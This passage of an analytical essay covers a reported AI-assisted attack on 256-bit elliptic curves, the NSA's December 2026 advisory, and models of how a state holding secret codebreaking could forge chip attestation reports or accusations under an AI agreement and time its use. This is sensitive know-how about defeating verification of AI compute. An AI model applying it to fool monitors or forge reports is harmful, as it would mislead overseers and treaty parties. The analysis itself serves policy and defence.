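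These examples mostly involve elliptic-curve groups of about 256 bits. P-256 is the best-known curve missing from the approved lists. EdDSA usually means Ed25519, which uses Curve25519, a curve of about the same size, and pairing-based cryptography mostly uses groups of about that size too. The NSA did not object to RSA, and it recommended 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys that cannot yet move to PQC. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

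He had a separate reason for thinking the attack needs no quantum computer. A better quantum algorithm would significantly threaten today's systems only if somebody had also made great progress in building a machine to run it. The NSA mentioned no such progress, and the discoveries had come from AI companies.

The checklist is weak evidence of a discovery, because P-256 has been off the NSA's list since 2015 and a checklist based on that list would have excluded it anyway. The recommended stopgaps are more informative, because the NSA is very unlikely to have told the operators of secret networks to build new root keys with RSA or P-384 if the attack had seriously weakened them. The later report in *The New York Times* makes Valsorda's reading considerably more likely, although its sources are anonymous.

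Steven Bellovin, a retired Columbia University computer scientist, largely agrees with Valsorda in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He infers that an AI system has produced an algorithm roughly good enough to threaten some curves. He is not surprised that longer keys survive, but he is more surprised that RSA does. RSA's survival suggests to him that the AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers, or perhaps that they have proved the problem hard. He also warns that the NSA worries about information that must stay secret for 75 years or more, so it may have good reason to act on an attack that most people could ignore.

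Nobody has published the attack, but a hypothetical one may help show how P-256 could be in danger while P-384 is not. P-256 has roughly 2^256 points on its curve, and P-384 has roughly 2^384. The best published methods take about the square root of that number of steps. Suppose the hypothetical attack takes only the cube root. The table assumes a state whose computers perform a billion billion steps a second.

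| Curve | Steps with a cube-root attack | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | About 2^85 | About a year and a half |
| P-384 | 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |

Such an attack might let a government recover a few very valuable P-256 keys, but no criminal gang could afford to recover even one. This would fit Whitehouse's remarks and the two American statements. But if somebody improved the method to take the fifth root, the same computers could recover a P-384 key in less than two days. Valsorda therefore treats P-384 and RSA as stopgaps and wants everyone to move to ML-DSA and ML-KEM as soon as possible.

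The table below separates what officials and the companies have confirmed from what rests on anonymous sources or inference.

| Question | Official and company statements | Press reports from unnamed sources | Inference by outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some cryptography in current use | Elliptic curves, perhaps only a weaker version | 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Curve25519 |
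| Who found it? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Anthropic in October, largely replicated by OpenAI in November | AI companies |
| Does it need a quantum computer? | No answer | No | No |
| How serious is it? | A "significant threat", but not "immediate and widespread" | Serious, but of unknown severity | Perhaps practical only for rich organisations |

### Which chips are affected

If Valsorda is right, Intel's SGX and TDX are vulnerable, because they use P-256 keys from the individual processor up to Intel's root key. Someone who recovered that root key with ordinary computers could forge certificates just as the owner of a CRQC could. For now, the NSA accepts AMD's P-384 and RSA keys and the P-384 keys in NVIDIA's GB200 switch trays. An offline licence that relied on a P-256 key in a chip's mask ROM would be among the hardest cases, because the key could not be changed. The NSA's advisory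 tells operators to decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch.

### Did the NSA already know?

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the blogger Andy Wang (2026) suggests that the AI models rediscovered an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit curves that the NSA had known since 2015 at the latest. On this theory, the agency kept quiet while the weakness was useful for spying and spoke up only when AI models proved able to find it. According to Wang, the cryptographer Alfred Menezes, who had earlier co-written an analysis of the NSA's 2015 changes, suspects the same.

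Wang's best evidence is an oddity in CNSA 1.0, the 2015 list of algorithms approved for information up to Top Secret. By the usual estimates, 3,072-bit RSA and P-256 are about equally strong. The NSA accepted that size of RSA but dropped P-256, which it had previously approved, and required P-384 instead. The same year it told vendors still using RSA not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves and to wait for post-quantum cryptography. The agency gave progress in quantum computing as the reason. Wang objects that a quantum computer would break RSA too, and that nobody was close to building one that could break either RSA or elliptic curves.

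He also points to the NSA's opposition to hybrid key exchanges such as X25519MLKEM768. The elliptic curve in a hybrid requires little extra computation and would still give some protection if the newer method failed, so Wang thinks the agency may have opposed hybrids because it knew the curve added no protection. Finally, he asks how the NSA could be confident, within weeks of hearing about a new attack, that nobody would soon extend it to P-384. Google appears to share this confidence, because Chrome is dropping P-256 certificates but keeping those that use P-384.

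Most of this has more ordinary explanations. Bellovin recalls that the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. By 2015 it expected to ask everyone to move again, to PQC, so a vendor that had not yet switched to elliptic curves could save money by skipping that step. This advice made sense even though quantum computers threatened both methods. The NSA also said that some older systems would last much longer than it had planned, which gave it a reason to put RSA back on the list.

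The NSA may have dropped P-256 to simplify its list. The previous list had P-256 for Secret information and P-384 for Top Secret, and CNSA 1.0 kept only the higher level. It dropped AES-128 in the same way, and few people conclude from this that the NSA had broken AES-128. Simplification doesn't explain why 3,072-bit RSA was good enough for Top Secret. That was possibly because RSA keys as strong as P-384 would need 7,680 bits and be slow to use.

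The NSA said it disliked hybrids because they were complicated and less efficient. In December it allowed X25519MLKEM768 because so much software already supports it. Valsorda thinks this makes the agency's original explanation more believable. In asking about P-384, Wang also assumes more confidence than the NSA has shown, since the agency accepts that curve only temporarily. Anyone who has an attack can immediately estimate how much computation it would need against a longer key, as with the cube-root example, but they cannot know how much somebody will improve the attack.

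Official statements do not settle whether the discovery was new. Whitehouse said it was, though he had heard about it from the Americans, and an agency that had hidden an attack for eleven years might not admit it now. But if Wang's theory is right, the NSA left much of American business exposed for those eleven years, hoping that no rival would find the same attack. The theory is possible, but no public document or witness supports it, and a discovery made in 2026 is more likely.

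If Wang is right, a very important secret lasted more than a decade and left little public trace beyond some puzzling advice. A state with a CRQC could protect its own systems with less risk of revealing its secret this way, since almost every government now tells people to replace elliptic curves.

### Where the curves came from

Some people had distrusted P-256 for an older reason. Two NSA engineers produced the numbers that define it and NIST's other standard curves in the late 1990s. P-256 has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, and the constant b comes from hashing a number called a seed. Anyone can check that the seed produces b, but nobody could remember how the engineers had chosen the seed. If the NSA had secretly known that one curve in a million was weak, it could have tried about a million seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve.

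In 2023 Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, or triple that if the winner gave the money to a nonprofit. A team at Anthropic, working with its AI model Claude, solved the puzzle on 16 October 2026. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026), written for the nonprofit that received the $36,864, reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time. The engineers could in principle have tried many starting times, but this method gave them far less choice than picking any number they liked.

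The finding makes it much less likely that the NSA planted a weakness in the curves, but it cannot rule out a weakness that the engineers did not know about. A planted weakness in P-256 would also not explain the December advisory, because the NSA's checklist covers Ed25519 too. The academic cryptographer Daniel Bernstein designed Ed25519's curve, and the NSA had no part in choosing it.

### How long a mathematical secret lasts now

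If the press reports are right, one to two months passed between Anthropic's discovery and the public warning. OpenAI took perhaps a month to find much the same thing. By comparison, academics took sixteen years to catch up with IBM and the NSA on differential cryptanalysis.

One month is not a reliable estimate of how long a rival would take to repeat such a result. The companies say they made their discoveries separately, but *The New York Times* says OpenAI "largely replicated" Anthropic's. OpenAI's researchers may have heard that there was something to find, which would have helped them, much as Google's announcement helped Schrottenloher reconstruct its quantum circuit. A laboratory that had heard nothing might have taken longer or chosen a different problem.

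American officials mainly fear that China will use enormous computing resources to find the same weakness, and then decrypt data it has stolen over roughly the past 15 years. By some estimates Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). If that were exactly right, a Chinese laboratory could match Anthropic's October result in January 2027. But Anthropic used an unreleased model, which may have been more than 90 days ahead, and success also depends on how hard a laboratory searches. Chinese researchers now know that an attack exists and have a good idea of which curves to study.

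Researchers already use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography. China published 119 proposals for new security standards in September 2026, and researchers in Finland and China compiled 556 findings from the first two months of testing. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026)). One model, from the startup Z.AI, contributed to 56. This is good evidence that the models are useful to codebreakers, but many new proposals contain mistakes, and finding a weakness in P-256, which experts have studied for more than two decades, is much harder.

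The US government has tried to slow the spread of such knowledge by slowing the research. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their work on AI-powered cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and one source said nearly two months had been lost. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise said in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was working with the companies on defence, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*.

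The critics are probably right about the long run. A pause might still be worthwhile if it gave people a few months to replace their keys before others learned the method. But it could also delay research into whether P-384 is safe, which defenders need to know before choosing a stopgap.

AI may shorten the lead gained from a secret mathematical discovery much more than the lead gained from a secret machine. A rival that rediscovers an attack for ordinary computers can use it at once if it has enough of them, but one that rediscovers a better version of Shor's algorithm still has to build a quantum computer. The owner of a CRQC might therefore keep its lead longer than Anthropic and the NSA kept theirs.

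An attack on ordinary computers would, however, be easier to hide while it lasted. Its owner would need no unusual refrigerators or lasers, and might be able to run it in an existing data centre. A party to an AI agreement might therefore have such an attack without having a quantum computer, and inspectors and intelligence agencies that watched only for signs of a quantum computer would miss the attack.

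### Who knew first

Britain heard about the discovery through its intelligence partnership with the United States. Neither government has said when that happened or whether other allies were told. Most countries learned of it from American press releases that did not name the algorithms.

Suppose that the United States, Britain, India and China had already belonged to an AI agreement that relied on P-256 signatures. For several weeks the United States, and perhaps Britain, would have known that a rich state might be able to forge chip reports, while India and China went on accepting such reports. The United States could have gained an advantage without forging anything, by giving less weight to the reports it received and sending more inspectors.

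This gap could become a regular feature of American policy. According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering requiring companies to show it any significant AI-assisted codebreaking result first, and is also considering security clearances for sensitive work. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the government will classify their own research and then forbid them to see it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". But one American official told *The New York Times* that the NSA did not think it had the legal authority to impose binding restrictions. If the NSA did see results first, other members of an agreement would have good reason to suspect that the United States knew of weaknesses it had not disclosed.

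The quick public warning in December does not show that a state would reveal a discovery of its own. Two competing private companies had found this one, rumours were already spreading, and officials feared that China would find it too. A government laboratory that made the same discovery alone would be under much less pressure to tell anyone.

The vagueness of the warning also did harm. Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure", which Segal says the official warnings had not claimed. Others feared that attackers had broken RSA, or that banks would be exposed within days. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low on 3 December, although nobody had produced a forged signature.

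In an AI agreement, a state caught by a genuine chip report could have used the same confusion to deny that the report was authentic, even if the chip had signed with P-384. If the NSA had named the weak curves, other members would have known which reports to doubt and could have kept relying on the rest for the time being. Naming them would also have told attackers where to look, but Valsorda published his answer on the day of the advisory, and a foreign intelligence agency could presumably have worked it out just as fast.

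## Models of trust and of when to use a secret capability

The warnings of December 2026 left governments unsure which signatures they could still trust. Two small models help show how such doubt would affect an AI agreement. One calculates how much a signed report should change a verifier's beliefs when the report might be forged. The other calculates when the owner of a secret capability should risk exposing it by using it. Nobody has measured the inputs to either model, so the numbers are assumptions, and the results mainly show which inputs matter most.

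### Belief after a clean report

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a chance p that a prover is cheating, and then receives a clean report, meaning one that shows no violation. Let d be the chance that a genuine report would expose a cheat, and q the chance that the prover can forge reports. A cheat can produce a clean report either by forging it, or by being unable to forge and getting lucky with a genuine one. An honest prover always produces a clean report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

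P(cheating | clean) = p[q + (1 − q)(1 − d)] / (p[q + (1 − q)(1 − d)] + 1 − p).

The table uses p = 0.2 and d = 0.95. The last column assumes that each genuine report gives an independent chance of catching the cheat.

| Chance that the prover can forge (q) | Belief in cheating after one clean report | After very many clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 11.1% |
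| 1 | 20% | 20% |

A verifier that doubts the signatures therefore cannot reassure itself by asking for more reports. With q = 0.1, its suspicion never falls below 2.4%, however many reports arrive. Raising detection to d = 100% does not lower that minimum.

If a state has a secret quantum computer, the other members will set q close to zero, because they have no reason to set it higher. From that wrong value, they will correctly calculate a chance of about 1.2% that the state is cheating, even if it cheats every day.

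The formula treats cheating and the ability to forge as unrelated, so it understates the probability that a prover with a clean report is cheating. A state that can forge risks less by cheating. If 60% of provers that can forge would cheat, and 20% of those that cannot, then with q = 0.1 that probability rises from 3.5% to 8.3%. The formula also assumes that honest provers never fail a check. In practice, some chips would break and produce bad reports, and a verifier used to false alarms might dismiss a real one.

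Iraq before the 2003 war is a real case in which clean results failed to reassure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002 that the programmes continued. They had almost no direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden weapons work successfully before, so they did not expect to find much. In the model's terms, they had set q so high that finding nothing hardly changed their minds.

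### Belief after a signed accusation

The same reasoning applies when one state produces a signed report that seems to show another breaking the agreement. Suppose the other members think beforehand that there is a 5% chance the accused is guilty. If it is guilty, there is a 50% chance that signed evidence comes to light. If it is innocent, there is a 2% chance that somebody frames it with a forgery. The probability of guilt, given the evidence, is

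(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.025 / 0.044, or about 57%.

The probability of guilt depends heavily on the chance that members assign to framing. If they put that chance at 0.1%, perhaps because they are thinking only of stolen keys, the probability of guilt is 96%. At 10%, it falls to 21%. To be 90% sure of guilt, they would have to believe that the chance of framing was below about 0.3%, and few governments could defend an estimate that precise.

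A forged accusation is thus most convincing while nobody suspects that forgery is possible. Once people suspect it, their doubt helps a guilty state as much as an innocent one, because a 57% probability is a weak basis for sanctions and denying that the evidence is authentic starts to sound reasonable.

In practice, members would assign a higher chance of framing to an accuser with a large quantum programme and a grudge against the accused, and a lower one to a small country with neither. A secret holder might therefore do better to let a neutral state "discover" the forged report, although one more party would then come into contact with the fraud.

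### Axelrod on the timing of surprise

A state with a convincing forgery may do better to save it for later. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied this choice in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). He counts cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as resources for surprise. Using one may reveal it, so its owner has to decide whether the current occasion is important enough.

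Axelrod illustrates the choice of when to use a secret capability with a dice game in which the player can accept a roll or wait for a better one. His results fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and an accepted roll pays $3 per point. A player who accepts any roll makes $7 on average. One who waits for a three or higher wins $13.50 on average and pays for an average of one and a half rolls, which leaves $8.25. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the prize. The best policy is to accept any roll at or above a certain threshold. Axelrod proved that a threshold is also best in his full model of surprise, though not in every more complicated model.

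He also suggests that better observation may make deception easier. The belief model shows one way this could happen. A clean report lowers a verifier's suspicion from 20% to 11% if genuine reports catch half of all cheats, and to 1.2% if they catch 95%. A forged report is therefore more persuasive when genuine reports catch more cheats, so engineers who improve chip attestation without protecting its keys may make those keys more valuable to steal.

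### A formula for when to use it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the earlier model to attacks on computers. In each period, say a year, the owner of a capability sees how much is at stake, s, and uses the capability if s is at or above a threshold T. The owner does not know future stakes but knows how likely each level is. The capability's value, V, is

V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV.

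Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The discount factor w makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now. S, which they call stealth, is the chance that the capability will still work next year if its owner uses it now. P, or persistence, is the chance that it will still work if its owner leaves it alone. The first half of the formula covers years when the owner acts, and the second half years when it waits. Solving for V gives

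V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and w = 0.9. With P = 0.9, S = 0.5 and a threshold of 3, the owner acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average. The top line is then 4/6 × 4.5 = 3, the bottom line is 0.19 + 4/6 × 0.36 = 0.43, and V is 6.98. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, the same calculation gives 5.77, which matches the published table. These are the values for three kinds of capability:

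| Use it when the stakes are at least | P = 0.9, S = 0.5 | P = 0.9, S = 0.1 | P = 0.5, S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | 3.85 | **6.36** |
| 2 | 6.80 | 4.22 | 6.06 |
| 3 | **6.98** | 4.48 | 5.45 |
| 4 | 6.76 | **4.55** | 4.55 |
| 5 | 5.91 | 4.26 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.23 | 1.82 |

The owner should act whenever the immediate gain is at least w(P − S)V, the future value that acting puts at risk. In the first column this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 6.98, or about 2.5, so the owner should act for a stake of 3 but not for a stake of 2. In the last column P and S are equal, so acting risks nothing extra and the owner should use the capability at once, even for a stake of 1.

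Decrypting a recording is close to the last column, since it leaves the victim nothing to examine. Faking compliance might resemble the first column. A forged accusation might resemble the middle one, because the accused knows that its chip never made the report. If these comparisons hold, a secret holder following the model would read everything it could, forge reports of its own compliance when a fair amount was at stake, and make false accusations only when more was at stake. However, choosing a neighbouring threshold makes little difference to the value obtained. In the middle column, a state that acted at 3 instead of 4 would lose less than 2% of the value.

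One machine would also serve all three purposes, but the model values each use separately. If exposure ended a flow of decrypted messages worth 2 points a year, the best threshold in the first column would rise from 3 to 5. Rare, very large stakes also raise the threshold. When Axelrod and Iliev replace the six stakes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for a 16 or a 32 if P = 0.9 and S = 0.5. The Allies followed much the same logic when they rationed the use of Ultra during the war.

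A few years of routine inspections that find no false reports should therefore give a state little reassurance. Its rival may be unable to forge reports, or may be waiting for a crisis to do so. Axelrod adds that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large.

### How well the formula fits real cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to several episodes, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm depended on four undisclosed software flaws, any of which somebody might have found and fixed, so its persistence was probably low. Its makers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and the attackers used it early.

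China's halt to rare earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute over a trawler captain whom Japan had detained, fits the model less well. China supplied 97% of the world's exports of these materials, which electronics makers need. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too soon because, under the model, it should have waited for a much more important dispute.

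These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after they knew what had happened, and when a government's choice did not match the model, they blamed the government rather than the model. China's leaders may have had reasons that the six-point scale leaves out, such as public anger at home.

Measuring the inputs in advance would be even harder. Some evidence exists for ordinary software flaws. Attacks through undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average, and others independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of flaws in two popular browsers within three years. No comparable figures exist for a secret quantum computer.

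### What happens as rivals change their cryptography

A state that moves to PQC makes a rival's quantum computer less useful whether or not the rival has used it. In the model, this lowers both persistence and stealth, because a capability can become obsolete even if using it does not expose it. The table therefore sets stealth (S) equal to persistence (P) multiplied by the chance that using the capability does not expose it.

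| Yearly chance that the capability survives if unused (P) | Best threshold if use has a 50% chance of exposing it | Best threshold if use has a 90% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

As migration speeds up, the owner should be willing to use the capability when less is at stake. Axelrod and Iliev found the same effect in the market for undisclosed software flaws, where each flaw is more likely to be found and fixed when more people are searching, so its owner should use it sooner. The AI discoveries of autumn 2026 could have the same effect on the owner of a secret mathematical attack, who would have to expect others to find it.

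The formula assumes that P stays the same every year, but a real migration may have a deadline. Suppose everyone stops accepting elliptic-curve signatures on a known date, the capability is certain to work until then if its owner leaves it alone, and each use has a 50% chance of exposing it. Working backwards from the last year gives these thresholds:

| Years left, counting this one | Use it when the stakes are at least |
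|---|---|
| 6 or more | 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

In the last year of a migration, the owner has no later use of the capability to protect. Forgery could therefore be more common then than in earlier years, and members might be least alert because they believed the problem was nearly solved. A manufacturer could avoid giving the owner this last chance by dropping the old keys without notice, but the date would be difficult to keep secret because every verifier has to know when to switch.

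Migration to post-quantum cryptography would not protect old recordings or chips with licence keys in mask ROM, so a state that had a secret codebreaking capability and many such chips might feel little pressure to use the capability soon.

Axelrod noticed a related incentive to use a secret capability in peacetime. If the capability may become useless in any given year, and important events are years apart, its owner runs a large risk of losing it before the next event. The owner may then prefer to use it on something less dramatic, such as influencing how a rival invests in defence. Forging compliance reports would suit this purpose well, because a rival that believed them might slow its own AI development.

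Both models also take the stakes as given, but a secret holder could raise them itself, for instance by starting a dispute just before an important vote. Neither model includes a second secret holder. If two states each had a quantum computer and suspected that the other did too, each would worry that its rival's carelessness might alert everyone and make both machines less useful. This risk would lower persistence for both and encourage them to act earlier.

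### Could suspicion alone end an agreement?

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if military investments were perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war would deter states from making ones that would quickly shift the balance of power. When states can hide these investments, they may be tempted to reveal a new weapon only once they have it. Their adversaries know this and may attack first without conclusive evidence. An AI training run concealed by forged chip reports would be an investment of this kind.

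The models can show roughly how strong the suspicion would have to be. Aarne and Petrie describe two states that each value a working agreement at 1, winning an AI race at U, and losing or catastrophe at 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability c. If it doesn't, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability f. Neither state gains by cheating as long as U(1 − c)f is below 1. In their example, U = 1.5 and c = 0.1, so the agreement holds as long as f is below 0.74.

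They think quick detection would probably keep f below that level. Forgery would raise f by giving the cheat more time. If f reached 0.9, cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215, and the secret holder would gain by breaking the agreement unless it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 26%.

The same model extends to an honest state that suspects its rival. Assume its chance of winning is 50% if it leaves while the rival is honest, 30% if it leaves after the rival has begun cheating, and 10% if it stays and the rival is cheating. The last figure corresponds to f = 0.9.

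| | Rival is honest | Rival is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0.135 |
| Leave and race | 0.675 | 0.405 |

Leaving lowers the state's payoff by 0.325 if the rival is honest and raises it by 0.27 if the rival is cheating, so the state should leave only if it thinks cheating is more than 55% likely. In the belief model, even a verifier that thought forgery was 50% likely put the chance of cheating at only 11.6% after a clean report. On these numbers, doubt about the signatures would not be enough to end the agreement.

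This conclusion is fragile. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the state should leave at 22%. Suspicion can also lead to more suspicion. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational opponents could come to have a much larger fear of attack because each fears what the other fears. Here, a state might trust its rival to comply but worry that the rival no longer trusts it and is about to leave. Adding that risk to the risk of cheating could make leaving worthwhile.

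The model also assumes that the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects cheating, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is too simple. A state under suspicion could accept more intrusive inspections for a while, and members could respond to a small violation without abandoning the agreement. A worried government might also remain a member rather than leave, while keeping more chips in reserve and preparing a secret project of its own. The agreement would still formally exist, but it would do less to slow the race.

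The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that governments stay in agreements too long. In its view, Washington tends to avoid serious action on violations in order to protect the arms control process, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The United States complained for years about Soviet missile telemetry before Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits, which partly supports this view. The institute sees such patience as a danger to American security, but it would also help an agreement that its parties were honouring survive a false rumour about a quantum computer.

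Iraq is the best counterexample, since suspicion of Iraq contributed to a war over weapons that did not exist, but it is a poor guide to an agreement between great powers. The United States was able to invade Iraq and willing to accept the consequences, and it was already trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A nuclear-armed state accused of forging chip reports would be much harder to attack, so mistrust would be more likely to lead to a renewed AI race than to an invasion.

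### An agreement that one side can secretly check

A secret holder might want to preserve the agreement because it could check its rivals better than they could check it. Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other watches. They find that an agreement without inspections can work if and only if the watching state's own monitoring is good enough. Slightly rewritten, their condition is

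δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλA − k.

Here δ is how much states value the next period relative to this one. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects the attempt if it has not yet succeeded. R is the value the agreement creates, which the cheat stands to lose, A is what the cheat would gain by being armed instead of punished, and k is the cost of arming. With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, R = 2, A = 10 and k = 0.15, the agreement works if τ is at least 36%.

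History offers some support. The naval treaties between the world wars had no inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction years before it was finished. Talks in 1964 on freezing nuclear forces failed, but SALT I succeeded after satellites made missiles easier to count. This kind of monitoring could still miss smaller violations, such as the excess weight of Japan's cruisers.

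Satellites helped partly because both sides knew about them. The model likewise assumes that each state knows how well the other can detect cheating, and a secret quantum computer breaks this assumption. Suppose that reading a rival's messages raises the computer owner's chance of detecting cheating to 90%, but the rival thinks the chance is 20%. The rival will cheat, because 20% is below the 36% needed to deter it, and the owner will probably find out. Secret checking gives the owner warning and reassurance but gives the rival no extra reason to comply. To deter cheating without revealing the computer, the owner would have to let the rival think that the owner had excellent spies.

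Reading a rival's messages could also reveal too little. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably verify compliance with AI rules through its own monitoring alone, partly because it is much harder to show that a forbidden project does not exist than that a declared one does. A quantum computer would help the state find a forbidden project only if the rival mentioned it in messages the state intercepted.

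Secret codebreaking could also reveal too much. In one of Coe and Vaynman's examples of the transparency-security trade-off, Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. A state whose messages are being read gives up such secrets without knowing it. The codebreaking state may then decide that it can win a conflict or an AI race, and find the agreement less attractive.

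The holder might still prefer to stay in the agreement, at least in name, because members that complied would develop AI more slowly and keep sending reports that the holder could read. With f = 0.9 in the model of Aarne and Petrie, cheating behind forged reports was worth 1.215, compared with 1 for complying. The holder would lose that advantage if it left openly. A government that strongly defends the agreement may therefore be complying with it, or may be the member that benefits most from the others' compliance. Only a holder that greatly feared an uncontrolled AI race would have a strong reason to limit its use of the secret to checking compliance.

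If such a holder found a rival cheating, it would also have to decide whether to publicise the violation. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, model a well-informed state that wants to protect a set of international rules. In their model, the state should publicise a violation if this will make the violator stop, or if other states will keep complying regardless. It should hide the violation if the violator will not stop and the news would lead others to break the rules too. They found that American officials had followed this pattern in handling several secret nuclear weapons programmes.

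Hiding violations also does harm, because members who know it happens will wonder what else nobody has told them. If they later learned that one member had been reading everyone's messages, they would have good reason to ask which violations that member had hidden.

Even when publicity would help, the holder would want to protect its source. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, suggest giving such intelligence to an international organisation that can keep it secret and act on it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers shared intelligence risky for both the agencies and the inspectors but critical to effective verification. But if the holder was also forging its own reports, it would have to worry that the inspectors it had helped might later visit its own data centres.

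## Verification that does not rest on a single signature

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre does not rely on digital signatures, so a state could not use a quantum computer to deceive them directly. Proposals for verifying AI agreements combine physical and cryptographic checks, and secret codebreaking would weaken some proposals much more than others. Engineers first faced this problem when planning how to monitor a nuclear test ban.

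### The seismometer in the borehole

In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed test ban. Each station would sit in a borehole on Soviet territory and send its readings to the United States. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988), calls the Soviet Union the host and the United States the monitor. These roles correspond to the prover and the verifier in an AI agreement.

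The monitor had to know that the host had not replaced the readings with false ones, while the host had to be able to read every message to check that the station sent home no more than the treaty allowed. Encrypting whole messages would have satisfied the monitor but not the host.

In 1972 Gustavus Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise that used single-key cryptography, the only kind then publicly known. The sensor would send its readings unencrypted, along with a short authenticator, a number it calculated from the whole message by repeated encryption with a secret key. The host could read the data at once but could not check the authenticator until the monitor later handed over the key. If the host could then reproduce the authenticator, it would know that the monitor had hidden nothing in it. With a new key for each short block of data, the host would wait little longer than a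 signal takes to travel to a satellite and back.

The monitor could trust these readings but could not use them to convince anyone else, because it had the same key as the sensor and could have made a valid authenticator for an explosion that never happened. If the United States had shown the United Nations a record of a Soviet test, the Soviet Union could have called it a forgery, and the Americans could not have proved otherwise. This mattered a great deal if other countries had to agree on the response, but not if the United States meant to respond alone, as it did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium.

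Public-key cryptography removed the delay. The sensor would sign each message with a private key, which it would erase if anyone tampered with the sensor. The host could check the signature before letting the message leave the country. But the Americans would have installed the private key, so they could still have forged a message.

### Three signatures from three builders

Simmons's group considered building a single key from secret contributions by the host, the monitor and a third party, so that none of them would know the whole key. They gave this up because it was hard in practice to find equipment that everyone would trust. Instead, each party would build its own signing device, with a private key that only it knew, and all three devices would process the same readings. Everyone would have all three public keys, and a reading would count as proof only if all three signatures were valid.

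| Who tries to forge a reading | Private keys available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Its own | The other two signatures are missing |
| The monitor | Its own | The other two signatures are missing |
| The host and the third party together | Two | The monitor knows that its own device did not sign |
| The monitor and the third party together | Two | The host knows that its own device did not sign |
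| Any party with a CRQC | All three | The forgery passes every check |

The host could not escape a genuine accusation by publishing its private key and claiming the monitor had used it, because the monitor would still have lacked the third party's key. In another 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons wrote that after nearly two decades "a complete technical solution is in hand".

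The solution was complete as long as nobody could calculate a private key from a public one. All three public keys were available to everyone, so a party with a CRQC could have recovered the other two private keys and signed alone. A host could have hidden a test by forging quiet readings, and a monitor could have forged readings of an explosion that never happened.

Simmons noted that the three parties could use different algorithms. This is a good precaution, but with the methods available in 1988 it would not have protected against a quantum computer. RSA and the main alternative, ElGamal, looked like separate risks because they depend on different mathematical problems, but Shor's algorithm breaks both.

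A host that forged readings to hide an explosion could still have been caught by seismometers in other countries, which can detect large explosions from far away. The nearest equivalent for an AI training run is heat, which is much weaker evidence.

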